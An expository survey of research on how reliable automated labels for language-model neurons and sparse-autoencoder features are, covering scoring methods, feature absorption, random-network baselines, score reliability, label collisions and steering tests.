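Huang and colleagues use an invented neuron to show how an inaccurate label can get an excellent score. The neuron activates only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The original scoring method used ten passages per neuron, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. The top five all contain "2000", so the label predicts them correctly. The error can only show up if one of the random passages contains "2001". If a share p of all passages do, the probability of this is

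1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p.

Suppose one passage in 1,000 contains "2001". The error then has about a 0.5% chance of appearing in the test, and if it doesn't appear, the label can get a perfect score. Adding more random passages raises the chance of catching the error very slowly.

| Random passages in the test | Chance that at least one contains "2001" |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
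| 3,000 | 95% |

If the test sentences come from the label instead, about half of them contain "2001", and the neuron doesn't activate on any of those. A handful of sentences is enough to show that the label's precision is only 0.5.

A label that is too narrow can go unnoticed for the same reason. If a neuron activates strongly on "2000" and weakly on "1900", the top passages will support the label "2000", and a random passage will seldom contain "1900". Sentences written from the label won't reveal the error either, because none of them would mention 1900. To find it, a researcher has to search for text that activates the neuron weakly. Checking whether a label is too broad or too narrow therefore requires two different sets of text.

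### Human ratings of more than the top examples

Human raters can miss the same errors if they judge a label only from a unit's top-activating inputs. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that this measures only recall and does not show whether the label fits weaker activations. For example, if a neuron in an image model activates on spaniels, raters will agree that "animals" fits all its top images. They never see that the neuron does not activate on a picture of a cat, so they approve a label that would lead readers to overestimate what the neuron responds to.

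In *Beyond Top Activations*, the final version of the study, Oikarinen and colleagues showed each rater a label and 15 images from across the whole dataset, and asked which images the label fitted. The score was the correlation between these judgments and the neuron's activations. Having people rate all 50,000 images for a single neuron and label would have cost about $600, so the researchers instead used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose 180 informative images, and corrected the result for this uneven selection. With three raters per image, they could evaluate 1,000 pairs of neurons and labels for $2,160.

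The raters were wrong about 23% of the time, which is a serious problem when a concept is rare. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 images contain the concept and the raters' errors are independent. A single rater would correctly mark 77 images and wrongly mark 2,277. Even when three raters all marked an image, they would be right only a little more than a quarter of the time. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the ratings with SigLIP's estimate of whether the concept was present.

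One study compared five labelling methods on 100 neurons from each of two image models. The best method, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. Two methods that use large language models did no better than simpler ones, even though some of their labels were very accurate. The researchers attribute this to the labels' uneven quality and to labels written from the strongest activations being too specific, a problem Paulo and colleagues also found with SAE features. Someone relying on such labels would underestimate the range of inputs that activate a neuron.

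Linear Explanations was the only method designed to fit the whole range of activations, which probably explains its lead. But it uses SigLIP to write its labels, so an evaluation that relies on SigLIP may favour it. In the 2025 version, it still came first, by a smaller margin, when the researchers combined the ratings without SigLIP's estimates.

The labelling methods only partly explain the low correlations. A yes-or-no judgment cannot capture how strongly a neuron activates, and no single concept fits a polysemantic neuron. Oikarinen and colleagues raised the automated score of Linear Explanations on one model from 0.30 to 0.35 by letting it combine several concepts, about two per neuron on average. They expect language-model labels to do better on SAE features, which tend to have more consistent meanings than neurons.

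### The same sentence in three languages

Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested whether labels hold across languages, using 300 sentences from news stories, instructional texts and travel guides. Each sentence had professional translations into Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful here because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. A fixed rule converts one into the other, so the two versions have exactly the same words and meaning. Karne also had Claude Opus 4.6 write paraphrases, which native speakers checked and corrected.

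Karne ran all the versions through Google's Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features were active on the last token of each. Karne then compared pairs of versions using the Jaccard index, which is the number of features active on both divided by the number active on at least one. The index averaged 0.39 between an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and 0.13 between an English sentence and an unrelated Russian one. In a middle layer, where about 22 features are active on each text, these figures would correspond to roughly 12 and 5 shared features. Many features therefore seem to follow meaning even when the language, alphabet and wording all change.

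Karne then tested the labels. The test used features that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, with labels from Neuronpedia that describe meaning instead of spelling or language. Each such feature, together with the sentence that activated it, forms one pair. For any other version of the sentences, such as Serbian in Cyrillic letters, the miss rate is

miss rate = (pairs in which the feature is silent on that version) / (all pairs).

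At layer 53, the feature did not activate on the Serbian Cyrillic version in about 482 of 1,392 pairs, a miss rate of 34.6%. The table shows the results for all four layers that had labels.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin letters | Serbian, Cyrillic letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
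| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed Serbian 30.1% of the time on average, about four times as often as they missed an English paraphrase. The gap was larger in Gemma-3-1B, the smallest model Karne tested, where features in the last layer studied missed Serbian 53.8% of the time and the English paraphrase 5.9%.

The fourfold gap is an upper bound, because Karne selected features that were active on the English original, which gives an English paraphrase an advantage. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets does not have this problem. At layer 53, features missed the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as the Latin one, although the content was identical. Karne suggests that features work best on the kinds of text the model saw most in training. English makes up 40–45% of web pages in a large public collection, while Serbian makes up less than 0.3%.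 These figures would fit this explanation, but the study does not test it.

The measure is also strict because Karne looked only at the last token. A feature that was active earlier in the sentence but not at the end counts as a miss.

Even with these misses, the features were far more active on the Serbian translations than on unrelated Serbian text. At layer 53, they were inactive on about 96% of unrelated Cyrillic sentences, compared with 34.6% of the translations. A reader could wrongly assume from a label such as "mice" that the feature works only in English, though much of the concept carries over, or that it works equally well in every language.

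A feature labelled "mice" was active on the English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian versions of a sentence about diabetic mice, but not on the Cyrillic Serbian version. Here the label names the right concept, and the feature fails to respond to it. Other misses have a different explanation. A feature labelled "emergency preparedness" was inactive on the Cyrillic Serbian version of a sentence about negotiations with prisoners, which has little to do with the label. Its activity on the other three versions is more puzzling.

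Karne checked 60 misses by hand to see how common this was. The label at least partly fitted the feature's top examples in 92% of cases, but the labelled concept was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the other 42%, the feature was active on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence that did not contain the labelled concept. In these cases the label was already incomplete in English, and someone relying on it would miss some of what the feature responds to.

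The miss rates therefore mix two problems. Removing 42% of the misses wouldn't correct the rates, because nobody checked how often the labelled concept was present when the feature did activate. Karne was also the only judge and could see which alphabet the feature had missed. The gap between the alphabets was about the same when Karne included every feature, whatever its label described, so the gap comes mainly from the features. A better label could still warn readers about the gap.

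### Features that stay silent on text like their own examples

Researchers can test how reliable a feature is without using its label. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 short passages that activated a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. They define a feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activate it. For example, a feature whose passages all mention watermelons should also activate on a new sentence about a watermelon-eating contest.

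They applied this to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of the 1,347 that seemed easiest to understand (those with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9), 82 (about 6%) activated on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (about 2%) on no more than a fifth. People who read the examples and label for one of these features would expect it to respond to a whole class of text, when it responds to only part of that class.

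Tian and colleagues ran a blind check to test whether passages had failed to activate the feature because GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations. Annotators compared 62 of these passages with the feature's real examples and rated 79% of them "indistinguishable". They gave the same rating to 83% of passages that did activate the feature. They rated all 16 passages written for unrelated features as weakly related or unrelated.

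This shows that the failed passages looked right to people, so the obvious label is too broad. The feature may miss cases of its concept more or less at random, or it may follow a narrower rule that neither the annotators nor GPT-4.1-mini noticed.

In preliminary experiments, adding an automatic label to the prompt made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. After reading samples, the researchers thought the labels were sometimes too general and imprecise. GPT-4.1-mini had the same activating passages with or without the label, and the label apparently led it away from what they had in common. This resembles the results of the psychology experiments when names conflicted with numbers, although the reader here was a language model.

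Sensitivity was lower in larger SAEs, averaging 0.92 to 0.94 in those with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The decline also appeared in smaller tests of seven SAE designs, including one meant to avoid the problems of large dictionaries. Larger SAEs are attractive because their features tend to be more specific and easier to describe, but readers have to be more careful about assuming that a feature activates on all the text its label describes.

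Tian and colleagues computed these averages after dropping features that rarely activated or that often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 79% of the features in the million-feature SAEs and 51% in those with 65,000. The results therefore apply to common features that need little context, and may not cover a feature for something as complex as deception.

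### Feature absorption

Some of these gaps have a known cause. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) examines features that seem to detect a word's first letter. In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 activates on most tokens that start with S, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short" such as "SHORT", activates instead. The researchers call this feature absorption because the more specific feature replaces the general one on some tokens.

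The penalty that keeps an SAE's coefficients small encourages this. Suppose a model represents each word with two numbers. The first is 1 if the word starts with S, and the second is 1 if the word is "short". "Sun" is then (1, 0) and "short" is (1, 1). An SAE could learn the directions f₁ = (1, 0) for "starts with S" and f₂ = (0, 1) for "short", but it would need both to rebuild "short". It could instead keep f₁ and change f₂ to (1, 1)/√2, which already includes the "starts with S" component.

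| Word | Activation | Coefficients with tidy directions | Sum | Coefficients with absorption | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sun" | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| "short" | (1, 1) | 1 and 1 | 2 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both versions rebuild the two words perfectly, but absorption gives a smaller sum, so training favours it. Absorption requires the SAE to switch the first feature off for "short", which it can do by computing the first coefficient as ReLU(x₁ − x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the two numbers in the activation. This gives 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short". The SAEs in the study can learn this rule because they use separate weights for computing coefficients and for rebuilding the activation.

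Chanin and colleagues also produced absorption on purpose. They trained a small SAE on artificial data built from four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one occurred only together with another, the SAE merged them as in the example.

Gemma's activations still contain information about the first letter of "short", which a simple classifier trained on them can recognise. Setting feature 1085 to zero on "short" reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than zeroing any other feature. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with S" part of the feature's direction. In a forum discussion of *A is for Absorption*, co-author Joseph Bloom wrote that the work is not about how models really work but "about how SAEs obscure how models work".

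The label "starts with S" would lead readers to wrongly expect feature 6510 to activate on "short". If they looked at the features active on "short" and did not find "starts with S", they might conclude that the model had not represented the word's first letter. A label such as "the word short" for feature 1085 would not correct them, because it describes when the feature activates but not that the feature also carries the spelling.

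Absorption is hard to notice from a feature's page. The top-activating examples for feature 6510 all start with S, and "short" is missing because the feature doesn't activate on it. Random test passages seldom reveal absorption, for the same reason they seldom reveal the error about "2001". Chanin and colleagues therefore call absorption an interpretability illusion.

Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides a general feature into several narrower ones. For example, one of the SAEs has separate features for tokens that begin with "l" and tokens that begin with "L". Splitting does little harm if the reader finds both features, because each has a clear rule. With absorption, the general feature still looks general, and its exceptions seem arbitrary.

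Chanin and colleagues measured how common absorption is by looking for tokens whose first letter the simple classifier identified correctly but on which none of the main features for that letter were active. They counted a case only if one other feature clearly represented the letter instead. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of tokens the classifier got right. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in SAEs with more features or with fewer features active at a time. The true rate is probably higher than the measured one, because the method excludes cases where a main feature is weakly active or where several features represent the letter together.

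*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) formally defines absorption as occurring when μ(C ∩ θᶜ) > 0. Here C is the set of inputs that contain the narrower concept, θᶜ is the set on which the general feature is inactive, and μ measures how much of the data falls into both. Even a tiny overlap counts, so for someone who relies on a label, the rate of absorption matters more than whether it occurs at all.

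First letters are a convenient test because everyone agrees on the answers, and a computer can check thousands of words. Deception has no comparable set of agreed answers. If one feature responds to deception in general and another to phishing emails, the general feature could fail to activate on those emails, and a researcher who monitored only the feature labelled "deception" would miss them.

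## What a high label score shows

Studies from 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on three conclusions a reader may draw from a high label score, such as 0.95 out of 1: that the model learned the labelled concept in training, that another run of the test would give about the same score, and that the label distinguishes this feature from others.

### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested the first assumption with null models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and on altered versions of those models. Some of the changes involve embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input.

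| Version | How it differs from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Step 0 | Has the parameters the model started with, before any training |
| Randomised, including embeddings | Has random numbers in place of all parameters, with the same average and spread as the trained ones |
| Randomised, excluding embeddings | As above, but keeps the trained embeddings |
| Control | Keeps the trained parameters, but each token gets new random numbers every time it occurs |

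Llama 3.1 70b labeled 100 randomly chosen features from each SAE and then scored the labels, mainly by fuzzing. The score was the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the scorer rates a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one. Guessing gives 0.5.

In the largest model, labels for the untrained and randomised versions scored about as well as labels for the trained one, while the control stayed near 0.5. The results were similar with detection, with SAEs trained on ten times as much text, and with other dictionary sizes. In the control, the model receives a different input each time the same word occurs, so the features have no pattern to describe and their labels score poorly. The control shows that the scorer does not give every label a high score.

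A random network can have features that are easy to describe because it still treats a word in much the same way each time. Suppose an activation is x = 2f₄ + 1f₃, and the next layer multiplies it by a random matrix W. The result is

Wx = 2(Wf₄) + 1(Wf₃).

The directions have changed, but the coefficients are still 2 and 1, so an SAE can in principle recover the same two features. Real layers do more than one multiplication, but in toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, small random networks also seemed to preserve this kind of structure, and perhaps added some of their own. The researchers did not determine which effect matters more in language models.

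One feature in a randomised Pythia model activates on the word "tasks", even in a sentence about the tasks of mitochondria. Its label begins "Nouns mostly referring to tasks, responsibilities or jobs to be accomplished". Another activates on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and the explainer described it as nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Heap and colleagues list these examples without scores, so the second label may well have scored badly. But a reader could not tell from the wording of either label that the network was random.

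A label can get a high fuzzing score even if it is only roughly right. Some features of the trained model have reported scores, and a few of the high ones belong to doubtful labels. A label that begins with the words "The color" and "black" scored 0.993, but the listed examples include *The Black Arrow*, the Black Panthers and a blackjack site. The feature apparently responds to the word "Black" whatever it refers to. Another label, about words starting with "Re" that often indicate repetition or return, scored 0.961, but all five listed examples are names that start with "Kre", such as Kreep and Kreiger.

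The gap between label scores for trained and random networks narrowed as the models grew. Labels for randomised versions of the 70-million-parameter Pythia scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

Features in the random networks were simpler, too. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spreads over different tokens, using entropy, which is zero if all the activation falls on one token. Entropy rose from the early layers to the later ones in the trained models, but was usually lower and did not rise in the random networks. Features of the random networks that responded to a wider variety of tokens also tended to have worse labels. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and still had labels that scored well. A high score is therefore more informative if the feature's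 examples contain several different words.

Heap and colleagues do not claim that labels for random networks are false, or that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones. An SAE may be accurately capturing simple structure that is already in the text and that even a random network passes on. "The word 'tasks'" would be an accurate label for the first example, but its accuracy would not show that the network had learned what a task is.

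The study covers one family of models and one explainer, and its main evidence is that the score curves look alike. This shows that a high average score can occur without any learning, but not how often it does in current models.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse, keeping the trained language model and fixing parts of the SAE at random values. In one baseline, the decoder (the dictionary of directions) is random and stays fixed. In another, the encoder (the part that computes the coefficients) is random and stays fixed, except for the threshold at which each feature activates. In a third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder can change, but each direction has to stay close to its random starting point.

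GPT-4o-mini labeled 200 features from each SAE, basing each label on up to 15 of the feature's top-activating passages. It then used the label to predict which of 100 new passages activate the feature, half of which did. Its predictions were right 90% of the time on average for a fully trained SAE on Gemma 2 2B and 88% for the soft-frozen version. Both figures come from a single run.

This result is weaker evidence against labels than it first appears, because a label describes when a feature activates. That depends on the encoder, which was free to learn in the soft-frozen SAE. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, the activation patterns themselves were random and scores dropped. Only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, though some of these features still had convincing labels.

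The soft-frozen decoder also had room to learn. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start r, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. It could therefore become

v = 0.8r + 0.6u,

where u is any direction at right angles to r. If u stands for a real concept, v has a similarity of 0.6 with it. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any direction getting within 0.8 of a given concept is practically zero. That is right, but a similarity of 0.6 may be enough to be useful.

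The study is better evidence about what a feature's direction means. Steering depends on that direction, and a label can describe a feature's activations well even when most of the direction is still random. The soft-frozen SAE even matched the trained one (0.73 against 0.72) on a test of editing facts, such as changing the country that the model associates with Paris without changing the language it associates with the city.

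Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether SAEs miss structure, using artificial data built from 3,200 known directions. When some directions occurred much more often than others, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions, although they reproduced the data fairly well, explaining 71% of its variance. The fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent. These directions were independent of one another, unlike real concepts, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. But if something similar happens there, someone who searches a directory for a rare concept may find no label, even though the model represents the concept, because the SAE never learned a matching feature.

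### Scoring the same feature again

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, tested whether a feature gets the same score twice. They used two language models, Pythia-160M and the Swiss model Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features from each. They scored every feature by simulation, detection, fuzzing and a fourth method, purity, which measures whether the feature's strongest activations fall on passages that express the labelled concept. Then they changed one part of the procedure at a time:

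- the corpus (the Pile, a mixed collection on which the SAEs were trained, or web pages, Wikipedia or computer code);
- the sample of ten passages, drawn at random from the 100 that activate the feature most strongly;
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini);
- the wording of the label (the original or one of three paraphrases).

To measure how well the scores agreed, they used the intraclass correlation (ICC):

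ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

The variance between features comes from lasting differences, such as one feature being easier to describe than another, while the variance within features comes from the same feature getting different scores on different runs. An ICC of 1 means each feature gets the same score on every run, and an ICC near 0 means a feature's score on one run barely helps predict its score on the next. Estimates can fall below zero when repeated scores for the same feature vary more than expected from the differences between features.

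Suppose features A, B and C score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on the first sample of passages. The table gives the ICC for three possible results on a second sample.

| Second sample | A | B | C | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same scores | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| Different order | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.33 |
| Same order, but all scores 0.5 lower | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.18 |

The next table has the real results, with Pythia first and Apertus second. Van der Ben and colleagues call scores below 0.5 poor and scores of 0.75 or higher good.

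| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Sample of passages | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Low agreement between corpora is partly expected, because a feature may behave differently on code than on encyclopedia articles. It is more worrying that every score had poor agreement when the sample of passages changed, because the choice of sample is arbitrary and should hardly matter.

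The ranking of features was just as unstable. Two lists of ten features picked at random from 250 share 10 × 10/250 = 0.4 features on average. For simulation, the ten best features on one sample overlapped with the ten best on another no more than chance would predict (0.82 times the chance level on Pythia and 0.97 times on Apertus). For detection, the overlap was about twice the chance level on Pythia and no better than chance on Apertus. Fuzzing had the most overlap, at 6.2 times the chance level on Pythia and 4.5 times on Apertus, but even on Pythia the lists shared only about two of their ten features. By contrast, rewording the labels changed only about one of the ten best features for detection on Pythia.

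Some of the low ICCs for the sample of passages have a different cause. The average simulation score on Pythia was 0.52 on one sample and −0.12 on another, though random samples for more than 200 features should give nearly equal averages. The five samples' averages also ranked in the same order for both models, so the samples probably differed systematically. A shift like this lowers the ICC even when the features keep their order, as in the last row of the toy example. It does not explain why the lists of best features barely overlapped, because shifting all features equally leaves their order unchanged.

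Comparing the labels from different samples would not reveal the problem. For one Pythia feature, the explainer wrote nearly the same label about algebraic equations and variable assignments all five times. The simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise came from the test passages.

Very different labels can also get similar scores. One Apertus feature got a different label on each of the four corpora: headings and titles, physical properties of objects, attributions of statements, and assembly code. All four labels scored between 0.68 and 0.82 in simulation, though none scored above 0.65 in detection. Someone who saw only one of them would have had a fairly good simulation score and no hint of the other three, much as with the BERT neuron that seemed to be about songs.

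Averaging over several samples makes a score more reliable. If the errors are independent, the reliability of an average over n samples is

n × ICC / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC),

which statisticians call the Spearman–Brown formula. On Pythia, fuzzing would need about six samples to reach 0.75, and detection about 14. On Apertus, they would need about 16 and 40. Averaging cannot rescue simulation or purity, whose ICCs were no higher than zero.

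The study measures reliability, which is whether a test gives the same result when repeated. Van der Ben and colleagues say they do not measure validity, which is whether the scores capture how interpretable a feature is. The label about the colour black might score 0.99 on every sample and still mislead people about a feature that responds to the word "black" in any sense. So good reliability would not show that a label is right, but poor reliability is enough reason not to trust a single score.

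### One label for 101 features

A label can be accurate and reliable yet fit many features equally well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) analysed 722 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M that researchers had labelled by hand for a study of circuits. The researchers had used only 235 distinct labels, and about 82% of the features shared their label with at least one other. The most common label, "plural nouns", belonged to 101 features at 18 places in the two models.

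McCann measures the loss in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the possibilities in half. Picking out one of 722 equally likely features takes log₂ 722, or about 9.50 bits. If n features share a label, someone who knows the label still needs log₂ n bits to find the right one. For "plural nouns", that is log₂ 101, or 6.66 bits. The average over all features is

missing information = Σ (n/722) × log₂ n,

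with one term for each label. McCann gives the counts for the 15 most common labels, so their terms can be worked out separately. The figure for the less common labels below is what remains of McCann's total.

| Labels | Features | Missing bits (average over all 722) |
|---|---|---|
| "plural nouns" | 101 | 0.93 |
| "plural animate nouns" | 36 | 0.26 |
| "promotes singular verbs" | 25 | 0.16 |
| The next 12 most common labels | 164 | 0.87 |
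| 91 less common labels that features share | 267 | 0.63 |
| 129 labels that only one feature has | 129 | 0 |
| Total | 722 | 2.85 |

The labels therefore supply 9.50 − 2.85 = 6.65 bits, or 70% of the information needed to identify a feature. The label "plural nouns" alone accounts for a third of the missing information.

Each feature has a number that identifies it, so its label does not have to be unique. McCann also accepts that some repetition may be harmless, for example if a model represents the same concept in several layers. The problem arises when features with the same label behave differently and a reader treats them as interchangeable. Some features in this collection do share a label but behave differently. According to the researchers' notes, one "plural nouns" feature is active in algebra, others are active in scientific text or in several languages, and others predict words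 such as "are" and "were". Someone who saw only the label on a diagram would miss these differences and might wrongly assume that two such features have the same function.

The exact figures depend heavily on this collection. Thirteen of its 15 most common labels mention singular or plural, so it contains far more features for grammatical number than a random sample would. McCann's counts are also inconsistent. The paper reports 470 features from Gemma and 277 from Pythia, a total of 747, but reports 722 after removing one duplicate entry.

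Counting identical labels is also a crude method. It counts "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" as different labels, so it understates the overlap in meaning. McCann expects machine-written labels to match at least as often, but has not tested this. The labels in the study by Heap and colleagues often run to 20 words or more, so they will seldom match word for word, even when they describe the same thing. The one-word labels that Neuronpedia now displays seem more likely to match.

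Ordinary scores cannot detect the problem. If two features have the same label and activate on the same test passages, detection gives them the same score, however they differ elsewhere. McCann therefore proposes a discrimination score, which tests whether a label tells a feature apart from its closest neighbours:

1. Find the features that most often activate on the same text as the feature in question, for example the top eight.
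2. For each neighbour, collect pairs of passages. One passage activates the feature but not the neighbour, and the other activates the neighbour but not the feature.
3. Give a language model the label and have it estimate, for each passage, how likely the feature is to activate.
4. Count how often it gives the higher estimate to the passage that really activates the feature.

Suppose a feature activates on plural nouns in algebra. One neighbour activates on plural nouns in recipes, and another on singular nouns in algebra. With the label "plural nouns", the language model can only guess when it compares the feature with the first neighbour (0.5), but it can rule out the second (1.0). The label scores the average, 0.75, while "plural nouns in algebra" would score 1.0. McCann's formula gives no credit for ties, so if the model gave two passages the same estimate, the score for the first comparison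 would fall below 0.5. Counting a tie as half would fix this.

With eight neighbours and four pairs for each, McCann estimates that discrimination takes about 32 times the resources of detection. A less demanding alternative divides the detection score by the number of features that share the label. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would then fall to about 0.009. But anyone could restore the original score by rewording the label as "nouns in the plural", so this alternative seems much less useful.

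McCann has not tested either score. Discrimination looks well suited to finding labels that are true but too general. It would not solve the problem Heap and colleagues found, because "the word 'tasks'" would easily distinguish a random network's feature from its neighbours.

### One feature and an average

A high score for one feature shows that the label helped one language model sort one set of passages. If the set is small, even that is uncertain. Van der Ben and colleagues used a detection test with 20 passages per feature. If a label lets the model sort passages correctly 90% of the time, its score on such a test has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/20), or about 7 percentage points, so it could easily score 80% or 100% on a given set.

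People also tend to look at features because they scored well, which makes luck a larger part of the score. On Pythia, the average detection score over the five samples was about 0.62, and a feature two standard deviations above that would score about 0.73. With an ICC of 0.178, its expected score on a new sample is

0.62 + 0.178 × (0.73 − 0.62) ≈ 0.64.

Most of a top-scoring feature's lead would disappear if it were scored again on new passages. Anyone who picks features by their score should therefore rescore them on new passages before drawing conclusions from the labels.

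If the score holds up, a reader can infer that text matching the label activates the feature more often than the other text in the test. If the examples also contain many different words, the feature is probably more than a single-token detector, the kind of feature that random networks mostly produced. Neither result shows that the model uses the feature as the label suggests, or that the label fits this feature better than any other.

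Average scores can be much steadier than scores for individual features. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.61 and 0.63 on all five samples, even though the scores for individual features rose and fell. Researchers can use such an average to compare two labelling methods or two SAEs, provided they score both in the same way. Comparing averages from different papers is riskier. In the analysis by van der Ben and colleagues, SAE design accounted for at most about 15% of the variance in any score, while the corpus, sample, explainer and wording together accounted for far more. Researchers also need the average for a random network to learn whether an average reflects anything the model learned.

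Even a reliable average doesn't show which labels are good. An average of 0.90 could mean that every label scores 0.90, or that 80% of the labels are perfect and 20% score 0.5, which is no better than guessing. In the second case, someone who sees a feature labelled "deception" cannot tell from the average which group its label belongs to.

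## Checking labels by changing the model's activations

A label can accurately describe the text that activates a feature and still leave out what the feature does. For example, a feature labelled "opening quotation marks" might make "I" and "you" more likely as the next word.

Tests on new text only show when a feature activates. To find out what the feature does, researchers have to change its activation and see how the model's output changes. They can steer or patch the activation, or ablate it by setting it to zero.

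### Swapping a neuron's activation

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang and colleagues) follows its tests of precision and recall with an intervention, which it illustrates with the prompt "The year after Y is". The model should continue this prompt with Y + 1. Suppose a neuron has the label "years". The experimenter copies the neuron's activation from a run on "The year after 2000 is" into a run on "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should now answer 2001. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

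The reported experiments used other tasks, such as converting miles to kilometres, comparing two years, putting a verb in the past tense and naming a country's capital. The concepts in these tasks cover about 80,000 of GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL, or 27% of the total. The score was the share of swaps that produced the expected answer.

Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron's activation changed the answer as expected from its label. They therefore swapped groups ranging from 1% of the neurons to all of them, chosen by label, at random, or by how closely their activations tracked the concept's tokens. On most tasks, neurons chosen by label did about as well as random ones. The exception was numbers, where choosing by label beat choosing at random but did much worse than choosing by activations.

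Changing single neurons may have failed for reasons unrelated to the quality of the labels. If hundreds of neurons carry the year, changing one of them leaves the rest at 2023. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence against the labels, because it shows that the model contains neurons that affect these answers. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that tracked the concept best accounted for 80% of the effect, and the researchers did not find these neurons by using the labels. However, the tracking method had an advantage because it used activations on the test inputs themselves.

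### Steering in Claude 3 Sonnet

In 2024, Anthropic showed that turning up a feature that activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the bridge. This demonstration covered only a few chosen examples. A few months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) described a more systematic test of 29 features related to social bias and politics.

The model's score on a general knowledge test stayed fairly stable when the steering factor was between −5 and 5, but dropped sharply beyond that range. Within the range, some features did roughly what their labels suggest. Raising the steering factor for "Pro-life and anti-abortion stance" from −5 to 5 increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9%. The pro-life feature did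 not appear to activate on text about immigration, so testing its label on new text would not have revealed this effect.

Turning up the "Gender bias awareness" feature raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Many readers would expect awareness of bias to reduce it. Anthropic explains that its labels describe the topic of the text on which a feature activates, which doesn't show whether the feature increases or decreases anything. Getting the sign wrong was also the most damaging mistake in the calculation based on Miller's examination cues. The gender score may have risen partly because the steered answers focused on gender, which could count as bias on the test.

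These 29 features came from millions, and the researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. The study shows that labels can miss large side effects, but it doesn't show how often they do.

### One feature at several strengths

A typical steering test uses one feature at one strength. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) argue that this can make a label look better than it is. They studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B, a small model. They had labelled the feature "AI self-disclaimer" because it was highly active on answers that began with phrases like "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions, but".

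They asked the model eight questions about itself, such as "Are you sentient?", 12 times each at five steering strengths. At strength c, they scaled the feature's direction to length 1, multiplied it by c, and added the result to the model's activations at every token. The table includes two measures of whether the answers were still normal text.

| Strength c | Answers with a disclaimer | Variety of words (unsteered = 1) | Answers without heavy repetition |
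|---|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3.1% | 0.58 | 29.2% |
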